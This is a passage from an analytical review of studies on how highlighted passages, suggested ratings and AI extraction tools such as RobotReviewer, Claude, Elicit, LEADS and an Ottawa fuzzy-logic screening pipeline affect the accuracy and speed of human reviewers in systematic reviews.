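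It is still plausible that people adjust to a tool's average quality. If they do, workers learn to ignore highlights that are always useless. The drawback for good tools is that workers also learn to rely on highlights that are useful 99 times in 100, and are unprepared for the one that isn't. When useful and useless highlights are mixed, workers are slow partly because they are still checking.

The F1 scores don't confirm this. If trust made bad highlights more harmful, the score should have been lowest in the 66% condition, but it was highest there. However, that score is probably based on very few judgements, and workers had little reason to trust a tool that was wrong about one abstract in three. They also saw at most 18 abstracts, which left little time to form a habit, whereas a reviewer may see thousands.

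People may rely on highlights more when reading gets harder. Long abstracts were over three times the length of short ones, yet workers spent only one to five seconds more on them. On the technology criterion, workers with highlights spent less time on long abstracts than on short ones.

An experiment on factory inspection shows how this kind of reliance can lead people to miss things. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults in chocolate moulds with an AI that marked where it had found one. When the mark was in the wrong place, participants seemed to check that spot and neglect the rest of the mould. If the marked spot was clean, they would naturally conclude that the AI was wrong and the chocolate was fine.

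The equivalent in screening is a tool that correctly keeps a paper but highlights the wrong sentence. The reviewer sees that the sentence doesn't meet the criterion and rejects an eligible study.

### Tests with language models

Unlike a reviewer checking an AI tool, the crowd workers had no verdict to accept or reject, so the experiments can't measure over-reliance or error detection. The workers were also much less accurate than experts, who get over 96% of such decisions right according to Ramírez and colleagues. An expert might recognize a bad highlight more easily. The highlighting programs are obsolete, but this affects only the third experiment, since people chose the highlights in the first two.

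No one appears to have repeated the study with abstracts and highlights from a current language model. The nearest test in screening is *The Promise and Challenges of Using LLMs to Accelerate the Screening Process* (2024), in which people screened abstracts that GPT-3.5 had simplified rather than highlighted. They decided about 12% faster with the simplified text, and their odds of a correct decision were slightly but not significantly lower.

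Two experiments on other tasks added highlights to a language model's answers and counted how many wrong answers people caught. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave a verdict, with or without highlights on the words it labelled effective. The researchers arranged for 4 of the 20 verdicts in each condition to be wrong.

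| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts caught by tutors | 34% | 35% |
| Wrong verdicts caught by crowd workers | 25% | 21% |
| Average time, tutors | 5.9 seconds | 11.1 seconds |
| Average time, crowd workers | 6.9 seconds | 12.6 seconds |

Highlights had no significant effect on error detection or overall accuracy, and they made people slower. The texts were short, so highlights could save little reading. The design also gave highlights little chance to help, because three of the four wrong verdicts were rejections of effective praise. GPT-4 marked only what it considered effective, so in those cases it presumably had little or nothing to mark. False exclusions in screening are also wrong rejections, so the AI may likewise have little to highlight.

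Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) report more worrying results in *HoT*. They asked 63 students to check a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the model's reasoning as plain text, while others saw the same reasoning with coloured highlights linking facts in the answer to their sources in the question.

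Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for the plain-text group. They recognised 84% of the correct answers, compared with 79%, but only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72%. The evidence is stronger for the drop in error detection than for the gain on correct answers. If the students were split about evenly and the published spreads are standard deviations, the drop is about two and a half times its standard error, while the gain is smaller than its standard error.

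It isn't obvious why highlights lowered error detection here but not in the study by Chen and colleagues. One reason may be that the tutors and crowd workers already missed most of the errors when they saw only the verdict, so highlights could hardly lower detection further. Another may be that the students' highlights tied the model's reasoning to the source, and an answer that visibly draws on the right facts looks sound even if the reasoning that connects them is wrong. A passage beside a screening verdict makes the same kind of link. However, checking arithmetic is a different task from judging eligibility, and the students' highlights came with a full chain of reasoning, which most screening tools don't show.

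Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are right more than half the time. By their figures, highlights raise overall accuracy once the model is right about 75% of the time, and many screening tools are well above that. If the same rates applied to a tool that was right 97% of the time, highlights would raise the reviewer's overall accuracy by about five percentage points, but the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer missed would rise from 28% to 45%.

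## Supporting sentences in trials with systematic reviewers

The participants in the highlighting experiments were crowd workers, students and tutors. Experienced systematic reviewers have also checked machine output, but mostly for risk-of-bias assessment and data extraction, two tasks that come after screening. Assessing risk of bias means judging how likely it is that flaws in a study's design distorted its results. Data extraction means copying facts, such as the number of participants, from each paper into a table. In both tasks, reviewers search a full paper for the answer to a specific question, so the work resembles full-text screening more than abstract screening.

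### A form that arrives filled in

*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised study of RobotReviewer, a free tool that judges risk of bias in trials. The tool answers four questions about each trial: whether the assignment sequence was properly random, whether staff could predict the next participant's group, whether participants and staff knew who was getting which treatment, and whether the people measuring outcomes knew. For each question, it rates the risk as "low" or "high/unclear" and highlights sentences in the paper that support the rating. In the invented falls trial, a sentence saying that a computer generated the random list would support a low rating on the first question.

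The 41 volunteers came mainly from professional networks. All but five had completed at least one systematic review, and 27 had completed five or more. Each assessed four papers from a pool of 52. For two papers, the form was pre-filled with RobotReviewer's ratings and highlights, which the reviewer could accept or edit. For the other two, the reviewer chose the ratings and highlighted the supporting text by hand. The software randomised the choice of papers and the order of the two conditions.

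Reviewers took a mean of 755 seconds per paper with suggestions and 824 without, a reduction of 8%. The study's main estimate is a 25% reduction (95% confidence interval 8% to 38%). This estimate is larger because it comes from a statistical model that compares times as ratios, which limits the influence of a few very long sessions. Both figures matter for planning a team's workload, since the long sessions also take up working hours.

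Some of the saving was probably clerical, because reviewers without the tool had to find and mark supporting text themselves. The highlights removed that work whether or not they made the judgement easier.

Users liked the software, giving it a mean score of 77.7 (77.4 in the study's results section) on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey on which 68 or more is above average. They were less enthusiastic about the sentences it suggested. Just over half (56%) agreed that the suggested text was helpful, 51% thought it would improve the quality of the finished work, and six commented that many of the highlights were irrelevant. One user saw a "risk that reviewers would only focus on suggested text, not full text".

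### Why acceptance is a poor test

Reviewers left 301 of RobotReviewer's 328 ratings unchanged, or 92% (the study gives 91%). They edited the highlighted text more often, changing part of it for 113 ratings and replacing all of it for 13. They left it unchanged for the other 202.

Soboczenski and colleagues also compared the highlights with the versions that users submitted. On average, RobotReviewer had already marked 90% of the text in the final version (recall 0.90), and users kept 87% of what it had marked (precision 0.87). Highlights that users left unchanged raise these averages considerably because each scores 1.0 on both measures. Without them, recall is about 0.74 and precision about 0.66.

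The answer key for all these figures is the users' final versions, which the tool influenced because its suggestions were on the screen as users worked. The acceptance rate would be the same if 27 of the 328 ratings were wrong and users changed exactly those 27, or if 90 were wrong and users corrected only 27 of them (30%).

The study did not measure accuracy against an independent standard in either condition, so it can't show whether the suggestions made reviewers more or less accurate. It could have used the published Cochrane reviews that all 52 papers came from, since these typically record a risk-of-bias rating for each trial. The reviewers also made 328 ratings without help on papers from the same pool. The data are public, so anyone could check how often those ratings match what RobotReviewer would have suggested. If reviewers also agreed with 92% of its suggestions when they couldn't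 see them, there would be little reason to suspect that they deferred to the tool when they could.

Soboczenski and colleagues argue that reviewers engaged with the suggestions, since they still spent more than 12 minutes on a paper and edited over a third of the highlights. This is decent evidence that reviewers weren't clicking mindlessly, but weaker evidence that they looked for what the tool had missed. A reviewer can delete an irrelevant sentence after reading only that sentence, but has to read the paper to notice that it describes its randomisation differently three pages later. Users did add some text of their own, which made up about a tenth of the average final version.

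### How often reviewers agree with the tool unprompted

Other work gives a rough idea of how often reviewers would have agreed with RobotReviewer anyway. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, which used the tool, cites earlier comparisons in which it agreed with human raters 65% of the time on average, and human raters agreed with each other 79% of the time. Reviewers working independently would have disagreed with about 115 of the 328 suggestions at the first rate, or about 69 at the second, which treats the tool as if it were another person, whereas the reviewers who saw the suggestions changed 27.

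That gap suggests deference but doesn't prove it, because the papers and raters were different and the tool's agreement with people ranged from 39% to 91% depending on the question. Disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean error, since two careful reviewers can reach different, defensible ratings from the same vague sentence about blinding. A reviewer who accepts a defensible suggestion has not over-relied on the tool.

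*Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022) studied RobotReviewer in two live reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Six reviewers assessed 26 trials. They read the tool's assessments, recorded their own ratings and then agreed on a final version with a colleague. They accepted 83% of the tool's ratings. When they met to reach a consensus, they kept 81% of the individual human ratings.

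Jardim and colleagues conclude that RobotReviewer was as accurate as any one of the researchers, but the two percentages measure different things. The reviewers could see the tool's rating before giving their own, but were supposed to rate the trials independently of each other. Their agreement with the tool may therefore include some deference that their agreement with each other does not. The reviewers also chose between three ratings (low, unclear and high) and the tool between two, which gave the reviewers more ways to disagree with each other. Because both reviewers in a pair saw the same suggestions, their consensus was not independent of the tool.

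The pattern of corrections is more reassuring. The reviewers made 27 corrections to the tool's ratings, 13 of them on whether the people measuring outcomes knew who had received which treatment. They corrected about a third of the ratings on that question, compared with 12% on the other three. It was also the question on which they corrected each other least. People who were accepting suggestions without thinking would be unlikely to have concentrated their corrections like this.

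Reviewers' experience did not significantly affect the number of corrections, but it did affect how they felt about the supporting sentences. Those with less than two years' experience used the sentences to find the relevant part of the paper and didn't mind if some of the text was irrelevant, while those with ten years or more found the extra text distracting. One reviewer said the sentences were not always sufficient, so they also had to check the article, which didn't take long when the trial was well conducted. This is roughly how a supporting passage should work, but a remark in a discussion led by the team promoting the tool is weak evidence of what reviewers did when they were busy.

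Neither project leader wanted a fully manual comparison group, so the study can't show whether reviewers did better or worse with the tool than without it. A randomised trial could, and Arno, Elliott and colleagues described a plan for one in *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*. Covidence is a popular platform for managing systematic reviews. For a random half of the studies, one of the two reviewers would see RobotReviewer's rating and supporting text before completing the form, while for the other half neither reviewer would see them.

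The results appeared in *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022). Fifteen review teams signed up and seven finished, contributing 145 studies. Assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time with RobotReviewer's help and 90.2% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 9.3 percentage points worse with help to 6.5 points better, which met the trial's own criterion for calling the assisted assessments no less accurate. Assistance saved 1.4 minutes on average, but this result was inconclusive because the data were compatible with anything from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost.

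This is the best evidence that RobotReviewer's suggestions did not badly mislead experienced reviewers. If the tool agrees with people only 65% to 79% of the time, reviewers who accepted every suggestion would have struggled to reach 88.8%. This reasoning holds only if the tool did not influence the answer key. In a live review, the key is usually whatever the two reviewers agree on, and in the assisted group one of them had seen the suggestions. Because the other had not, the key is more trustworthy than the assisted reviewer's answers alone.

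In all three studies, reviewers who saw a suggested rating also saw the sentences supporting it, so the results apply to the rating and sentences together. The sentences could have prevented errors that a rating alone would have caused, or made bad ratings more convincing, but these designs would not detect either effect.

### Checking data that Claude extracted

Data extraction offers a cleaner test of expert checking, because a number in a table is usually either right or wrong. In Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025), two teams extracted the same data from 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one team, a person extracted the data and a second person checked them. In the other, Claude (version 2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded) did the extraction and a person checked it. Adjudicators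 then compared the two versions without knowing which team had produced which.

| | Claude, checked by a person | A person, checked by another |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Incorrect | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Extracted values that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The Claude team also took a median of 41 minutes less per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues warn that tracking time consistently was difficult. Much of this saving presumably came from having one fewer person read each paper.

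The two teams made major errors, those that could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected, about equally often. The reviews yielded 9,341 data items, so roughly 840 wrong items, including 230 major errors, remained in the Claude team's tables after a person had checked them. The Claude team left about 13 wrong items per study, nearly four of them major, and the human team left about 16 per study, four of them major.

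These are the errors that remained after checking. To work out how many the checkers caught, we would also need to know how often Claude was wrong to begin with. If 12% of its answers were wrong before checking and 9% after, the checkers caught a quarter of the errors. If 18% were wrong before, they caught half. Both calculations assume that the checkers never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

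An earlier test is a poor substitute for the missing number. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) reports that Claude 2, working alone, got 96.3% of 160 items right, a lower error rate than the six reviews had after checking. But the test used ten well-reported drug trials and 16 data items that the team had carefully defined in advance, so the lower error rate probably reflects the material more than the value of checking.

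In the same presentation's preliminary results, which cover two of the six reviews, error rates varied much more between reviews than between teams. In a review of ways to put mental health programmes for young people into practice, 5.5% of the Claude team's items were wrong, compared with 6.5% of the human team's. In a review of care for bereaved people, the figures were 13.6% and 15.4%, though the Claude team made slightly more major errors (3.9% against 3.4%). The time saved, measured as the difference between the teams' medians, was 72 minutes in the first review and 22 in the second.

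The answer key was stronger than in the RobotReviewer user study, because the human team never saw Claude's output and the adjudicators didn't know whose work they were judging. But the adjudicators went back to the papers to settle discrepancies, so an error that both teams made in the same way could be counted as correct. The true error rates may therefore be somewhat higher.

The study didn't test displayed passages, though it is often relevant to arguments about them. Published accounts of the workflow describe writing the instructions, running Claude and having a person check the output for completeness and accuracy, but they don't mention supporting quotes. The checkers may well have gone straight to the papers, and the result, good or bad, is attributable to Claude and the checkers.

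Another limitation is that the human team's second member checked the first member's table instead of extracting the data afresh. The study therefore compared checking a machine's work with checking a colleague's, and found them about equally good. In both cases, the checker saw an answer before forming one. The study didn't test whether checking a machine is as good as having two people work independently, which is the usual recommendation for screening.

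### Missing data have no supporting quote

Most of both teams' errors were omissions. The values in the tables were right about 99% of the time, but more than a tenth of the values that should have been there were missing. On the usual definitions of precision and recall, the teams missed about 14 or 15 values for every one they got wrong.

Supporting passages make it easier to catch wrong values, which were already rare, because the checker can compare the number in the table with the number in the sentence. If the table lists 23 people as having fallen and the quote gives 32, the error is obvious. But an empty cell has no quote, so to confirm that the paper doesn't report the number of falls, the checker has to search the whole paper, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

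Other comparisons show the same imbalance. IntuitionLabs' *Elicit AI Data Extraction Guide for Clinical Papers* (2026) summarises a study by Bianchi and colleagues, who compared human summaries of 20 trials with the output of Elicit, a commercial AI tool for literature reviews. Elicit's answer deviated from the human one for 4.3% of the data points. For another 45.7%, Elicit gave some of the same information but missed important data. A reviewer who checked Elicit's answers against its quotes could find every answer well supported and still not notice the missing data.

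False exclusions are even harder to catch. An empty cell leaves a visible gap in the table, which may prompt someone to look again, but a wrongly excluded study does not appear in the table at all.

### The Elicit trial

Elicit's marketing centres on the supporting passage, unlike the published accounts of the Claude study. The company points out that if a tool doesn't show where a value came from, reviewers have to search the paper for it, which uses up much of the time the tool saved them. In Elicit, reviewers can open the relevant quote, table or figure with one click. The company also cites a randomised trial in which Elicit's "hallucination rate" of 1.0% matched that of experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points.

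IntuitionLabs describes what is probably the same trial, reported in a February 2026 preprint on 50 trials of treatments for chronic disease. People who extracted data with Elicit finished a mean of 24.8 minutes sooner than people who worked alone (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 30.8), based on times they recorded themselves.

If these are the same experiment, it comes closer than the Claude study to testing a tool that shows passages during real extraction work. But the comparison group used no AI, so the time saved can't be attributed to the quotes. A low hallucination rate is also a narrow measure of success, because it normally counts invented data, and missing data were the bigger problem in the comparisons above. It is also unclear whether the 1.0% describes Elicit's raw output or the tables after people had corrected them. If the tables had been corrected, the figure partly reflects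 the reviewers' work.

Elicit looks weaker when tested alone. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* found that it was 81.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for human reviewers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Whenever Elicit and the human reviewer extracted the same information, that information was correct. The study suggests using Elicit as the second reviewer and treating agreement as a sign that the data are right.

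That is a sensible idea as long as the person extracts the data before seeing Elicit's answer. If the person starts from Elicit's answer and its supporting quote, some matches will only mean that they found it plausible. The feature that makes Elicit quick to check would then undermine the agreement rule. (Whether Elicit returns the same quote when someone repeats the extraction is a separate question, which comes up later.)

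Other extraction tools now display passages as well. *EviStreams* (2026) describes a free platform that shows each value beside the passage it came from and keeps two reviewers from seeing each other's work. Its evaluation found that clear definitions of the data fields affected extraction quality far more than the choice of model did, but it doesn't show how many wrong values reviewers would catch. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency in Clinical Trial* (2026) found that staff summarised trial protocols faster and more accurately with AI help, but the comparison was again with no AI.

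### What carries over to screening

These studies make it less likely that experienced reviewers accept a tool's suggestions without checking them. The reviewers edited RobotReviewer's sentences, corrected it most on the question where its answers differed most from theirs, and produced tables with Claude that were at least as accurate as those of two people. They worked with full papers, so the results are more relevant to full-text screening than to abstract screening, where showing the passage saves little searching.

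Passages can support data extraction more easily than screening, though. A quote containing the number 212 more or less settles how many people took part in a trial, but a quote rarely settles whether a paper is eligible, because that depends on several criteria and often on how to interpret them. Assessing risk of bias is more like screening, since the reviewer still has to decide whether a sentence about sealed envelopes, for example, is enough evidence for a rating. Some ratings are also based on missing information. If the report of the falls trial didn't include who measured walking speed, the risk would be "unclear" and there would be no sentence to highlight, as with many exclusions. RobotReviewer combined "unclear" with "high", and its user study counted changes by question, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers were more or less careful in checking ratings that lacked good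 evidence.

Errors were also common enough in these tasks to keep reviewers alert. About one in ten extracted items was wrong even after checking, whereas a reviewer confirming a good screening tool's exclusions may see hundreds of correct ones in a row. Reviewers who check carefully over four papers or one data table may not keep doing so over such a long run.

In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a language model called LEADS and tested it on screening itself with 14 clinicians. Each clinician chose ten studies from a list of 30 for each of ten review topics in their own specialty. They worked alone on half of the topics. For the other half, they saw the list ranked by LEADS, with its verdict on each eligibility criterion and a rationale.

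With LEADS, the clinicians found 81% of the studies that the published reviews had included, compared with 77% without it, and took 449 seconds per topic instead of 580. That saves about four seconds a record, or between three and four hours over a review of median size. Clinicians said the highest and lowest scores were most useful, because they could quickly include or exclude those studies, and that the rationales helped with studies with scores in between.

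This trial tested the right profession on the right task, but its comparison can't isolate the effect of displaying a source passage. The clinicians saw the ranking, verdicts and rationales together or not at all, and the rationales were in the model's words. Since they had to choose exactly ten studies from a ranked list, they could also have just taken the top ten. Whether 81% is good depends on what share of the eligible studies LEADS ranked in that top ten. If it had placed 90% of them there, the clinicians would have made its selection worse.

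Wang, Cao and colleagues report a bigger benefit on difficult topics. On topics that took more than 15 minutes, clinicians found 89% of the eligible studies with LEADS and 76% without it. But these two groups of topics are not comparable, because they were sorted by how long clinicians spent on them, and LEADS affected that time. A topic that took 15 minutes with LEADS may have been harder than one that took 15 minutes without it, or its clinician may have checked LEADS's answers unusually carefully.

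The rationales deserve some suspicion too. To create training examples for LEADS, the researchers gave GPT-4o each study, told it whether the study was eligible, and asked it to explain how the study measured up against each criterion. LEADS thus learned from explanations written to fit a known answer. Such explanations can be accurate when the answer is right, but when LEADS gets a study wrong, its training has prepared it to produce a fluent justification for the mistake. The clinicians' average recall doesn't show how often they recognized that such a justification was wrong.

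## Highlighted passages in AI screening of full papers

The clinicians who tested LEADS read its explanations without seeing the sentences behind them. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* describes a system that shows reviewers both. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, of the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, presented it in August 2025. Their software first selects passages that seem to bear on the eligibility criteria, and a language model then judges each passage on its own. (Other teams give the model the whole paper and request a quote along with the verdict, as *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) did.)

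When the software selects the passage first, the model receives only that passage and the criterion, so a reviewer can read exactly the text the model assessed. But if the software fails to select a sentence, the model never receives it, and a reviewer who reads only the highlights won't see it either.

### How the software selects a passage

The software cuts each paper into overlapping chunks of three to five sentences, starting a new chunk every one or two sentences. The 16 test papers produced 3,208 chunks, about 200 per paper. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

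There are four criteria (population, intervention, outcome and study approach), and each has an inclusion text and an exclusion text. A chunk's score on a criterion is

score = cosine(chunk, inclusion text) − cosine(chunk, exclusion text)

The subtraction is meant to filter out chunks that are merely on the right topic, since these should resemble both texts. The software then finds the criterion on which the chunk scores highest and calculates

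margin = highest score − second-highest score

A small margin means that the chunk fits two criteria about equally well, as a sentence about both the participants and their treatment might.

Nine fuzzy-logic rules convert the score and the margin into a degree of relevance between 0 and 1. In fuzzy logic, a score can be partly medium and partly high.

| | Small margin | Medium margin | Large margin |
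|---|---|---|---|
| High score | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Medium score | Maybe | Maybe | Accept |
| Low score | Reject | Reject | Maybe |

Take a chunk from the invented falls trial that mentions the diary of falls. Suppose its similarity is 0.52 to the inclusion text for outcomes and 0.44 to the exclusion text, for a score of 0.08. Its next-best score, on population, is 0.068, so the margin is 0.012. Suppose also that a score of 0.08 counts as 0.56 medium and 0.44 high, and that a margin of 0.012 counts as 0.6 medium and 0.4 large. (All these numbers are made up.)

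Each rule is only as strong as the weaker of its two conditions, so the rule for a medium score and a medium margin gives "maybe" a strength of 0.56. Three rules lead to "accept", and the strongest, for a high score and a medium margin, gives it 0.44. The software draws both results as shapes on a scale from 0 to 1 and finds the balance point of the combined shape. If "reject", "maybe" and "accept" are triangles that peak at 0, 0.5 and 1, and each falls to 0 where its neighbour peaks, the balance point is 0.55.

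A chunk goes to the language model if its relevance score is at least 0.4 and in the top 15% for that paper. The cutoff was typically about 0.45, so this chunk would probably pass. GPT-4.1-mini then reads the chunk alongside the criterion and returns "yes", "no" or "maybe", a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. A "no" reduces the chunk's weight or flags it as uncertain, but doesn't exclude the paper outright.

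### Why many weak scores add up to a strong one

To decide whether the whole paper meets a criterion, the software combines the degrees of relevance of its chunks, d₁ to dₙ:

support = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

The formula treats each chunk as an independent chance that the paper qualifies. Two chunks at 0.55 give 0.80, which seems reasonable, but the result is very different for 200 chunks:

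| Invented paper | Support from all 200 chunks | Support from the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Every chunk scores 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| One chunk scores 0.9, the rest 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the formula counts every chunk, a paper with nothing relevant in it can score higher than a paper with one decisive passage. The fuzzy rules could make this worse, because each chunk's score is the balance point of a shape, which is never at the shape's edge. With the triangles in the example, even a chunk that the rules reject completely gets 0.17, and 50 such chunks would give a combined score of 0.9999. The formula therefore needs to be limited to the top chunks, but Mortezaagha and Rahgozar describe the limit as optional and don't report how many they used.

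The chunks also overlap, a problem the limit doesn't fix. If each chunk has four sentences and a new one starts at every sentence, each sentence appears in four chunks. One ambiguous sentence that gives all four a score of 0.5 produces support of 0.94 and can take up four of the top five places.

### Sixteen eligible papers

Mortezaagha and Rahgozar tested the system on 16 papers from a project on modelling chronic diseases. Experts had judged all 16 eligible, so every paper should have met every criterion. The study compared the system with a statistical one and a "crisp" one that used hard yes-or-no rules.

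| Papers judged to meet the criterion (of 16) | Fuzzy system | Statistical system | Crisp system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 13 (81.25%) | 9 | 8 |
| Intervention | 14 (87.5%) | 7 | 9 |
| Outcome | 14 (87.5%) | 12 | 13 |
| Study approach | 12 (75%) | 12 | 7 |
| All four | 8 (50%) | 4 | 2 |

The recall of 75% to 87.5% on individual criteria is respectable, but a paper had to meet all four, and half of the 16 eligible papers failed at least one. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for that half runs from 28% to 72%. The system made 11 wrong rejections on single criteria across these eight papers, so five to seven of them failed only one. A more lenient rule, keeping every paper that met at least three criteria, would have kept 13 to 15 of the 16.

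The test included no ineligible papers, so it can't show how many of them that leniency would let through. A program that accepted everything would have scored 16 in every row. The table therefore can't show whether the fuzzy system is better than the other two or just accepts papers more readily.

Other researchers have tested their systems on sets that include ineligible papers. The system in *Streamlining systematic reviews with large language models*, which also retrieves passages before judging them, left 78 papers for people to check, including all 20 eligible ones. Its specificity was 99.6%, although that figure covers abstract and full-text screening together. Zabaleta and Lin labelled 200 full papers by hand to choose a model for full-text screening, but 172 of them were eligible, so the set provides little evidence about false inclusions.

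### The pilot with three reviewers

The pilot mentioned earlier reported 91% agreement (kappa 0.82), and the mean time per paper fell from 20 minutes to under one. The three reviewers rated 95% of the explanations for excluded chunks as clear or highly clear, compared with 99% for included chunks.

It is unclear what the 91% measures. The abstract calls it inter-rater agreement, which normally means agreement between reviewers, but the results section presents it as agreement between the reviewers and the system. Combined with the kappa, it implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement. For yes-or-no decisions with such high agreement, this means that both sides said yes roughly half the time. The correct verdict on all 16 test papers would have been yes, so the reviewers were probably judging chunks, or different papers. If they were judging the test papers as a whole,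 they accepted most of the system's eight false exclusions.

The time, under a minute, is also surprisingly short. In the main test, GPT-4.1-mini commented on 636 chunks, or about 40 per paper. At around 80 words each, that is 3,200 words per paper. Even if overlap halved the total, someone reading 250 words a minute would need over six minutes. In under a minute, they could read about three chunks. Unless the pilot showed far fewer highlights, the reviewers can't have read all the highlighted text, let alone the rest of the paper. They may have relied on the labels and explanations instead.

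In a separate check of all 636 comments, the researchers agreed with 611 (96%) and GPT-5 agreed with 625 (98%). Mortezaagha and Rahgozar sensibly treat GPT-5's figure as a sign of stability, not correctness. GPT-5 objected to only 11 comments, so it caught at most 44% of the 25 that the researchers considered wrong. The researchers and GPT-5 both had GPT-4.1-mini's explanation when judging, which may have made them more likely to agree.

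Neither the pilot nor this check counted how many times reviewers corrected the system's wrong verdict on a paper. All 16 test papers were eligible, so there were no false inclusions to catch. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar acknowledge that explanations could anchor reviewers and that only a future human-in-the-loop study could measure the effect.

### Good explanations for wrong decisions

A rating of "clear" is a weak substitute for that count, since an explanation can be clear, and even true, when the decision is wrong. *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in a related task. GPT-4 read the medical notes of diabetic patients and decided whether each patient met each of 13 criteria for joining a trial. Two clinicians then compared 486 of its explanations with the notes.

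| GPT-4's decision | Explanation correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong | 67% | 8% | 25% |

A reviewer who overturned a decision only when its explanation contained an error would catch at most a third of the wrong decisions. The problem may be smaller than this suggests, because some of GPT-4's "wrong" decisions were probably defensible. Wornow and colleagues suggest that either the answer key contained mistakes or clinicians could reasonably disagree, and the two experts who wrote the key had agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.54).

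In screening, a true explanation can also accompany a wrong verdict because the software selected the wrong passages. Suppose the Ottawa software selects six chunks about walking speed from the falls trial and misses the falls diary. For each chunk, the model outputs "no" with the explanation that the passage reports walking speed, not falls. All six explanations are clear and correct, because each describes only its own chunk, but the paper wrongly fails the outcome criterion.

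### How the decisive sentence gets lost

The cutoff is one way the falls diary can be left out, because it ranks all of a paper's chunks together, whichever criterion they fit best. A trial report may describe its exercise class in dozens of chunks and mention the diary only once. The exercise chunks can then fill the top 15% and exclude the diary, even if it is the only evidence for another criterion.

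Negation is a less obvious problem. The Ottawa inclusion text for outcomes requires "outcomes measured at the population level", while the exclusion text describes studies "not reporting population-level outcomes". These have opposite meanings, but an embedding model may place them close together because they share a topic and most of their words.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested this by comparing sentences with their negations. On average, the models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to another sentence of roughly similar meaning in 52% of cases. When the other sentence meant nearly the same thing, the negation was still closer in about 23% of cases.

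If the exclusion text is a negated version of the inclusion text, the subtraction removes much of the signal it was meant to sharpen. In the falls review, the two texts might be "the trial recorded falls" and "the trial did not record falls". The chunk about the diary, which is the best evidence in the paper, could have a similarity of 0.62 to the first and 0.60 to the second, for a score of 0.02. An irrelevant chunk about funding might get 0.15 and 0.14, for a score of 0.01, which is only slightly lower.

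We don't know how badly this affects the Ottawa system, because Cao didn't test text-embedding-3-large, the OpenAI model that Mortezaagha and Rahgozar give as their example. The pair report a higher mean score for included chunks than for excluded ones (0.087 against 0.033), but the software included chunks largely because they had high scores, so the difference doesn't show that the scoring works. A safer approach is to word exclusions positively, as the Ottawa exclusion text for population partly does when it names studies of "individual-level predictions". Changing the weight of the exclusion text might also help. The Ottawa formula always weights the inclusion and exclusion texts equally, whereas *E-SENS* (2026), a search method that also penalises similarity to unwanted content, tunes the size of the penalty on separate validation examples.

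Another option is a different kind of model. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search models could match each document to the right query when pairs of documents differed only in a negation. It also tested them on queries that explicitly excluded something. Only two kinds of model did reasonably well on both tests: those that read the query and the document together, and language models that rank a list of documents. The Ottawa software compares vectors it made separately, which is faster but loses more detail.

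The screening tool could also skip the selection and have the language model judge every chunk. The published cost is under $5 for about 200 papers, or at most 2.5 cents each. If cost scales with the number of chunks, judging all 200 chunks in a paper would cost about 12 cents, and judging each chunk against all four criteria would cost about 50 cents. Either amount is very little compared with the cost of a reviewer's time, and losing a relevant study would matter even more.

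A model that judged every chunk separately would still be unable to connect facts from different parts of a paper. When Wornow and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the chunks of a patient's notes that best matched the criteria, its results improved as the number of chunks rose from one to ten, but soon levelled off. On one of their two overall measures, GPT-4 beat the best earlier system when it read the complete notes, but no version that used selected chunks fully matched that system. Giving the model everything at once is now a common alternative. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), one of the comparison systems for matching patients to trials receives the whole patient chart and all the criteria in a single prompt.

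### What people miss when they read only an excerpt

A reviewer can make up for a badly chosen passage by opening the full paper. Whether this is necessary depends partly on what they are looking for. In *Less is Less* (Kazai, Mitra and colleagues, 2022), experienced judges rated about 12,000 web search results, first from the title, address and a short excerpt, and then with the whole page. They changed their rating after seeing the page in about 28% of cases, and slightly more than half of those changes lowered the rating.

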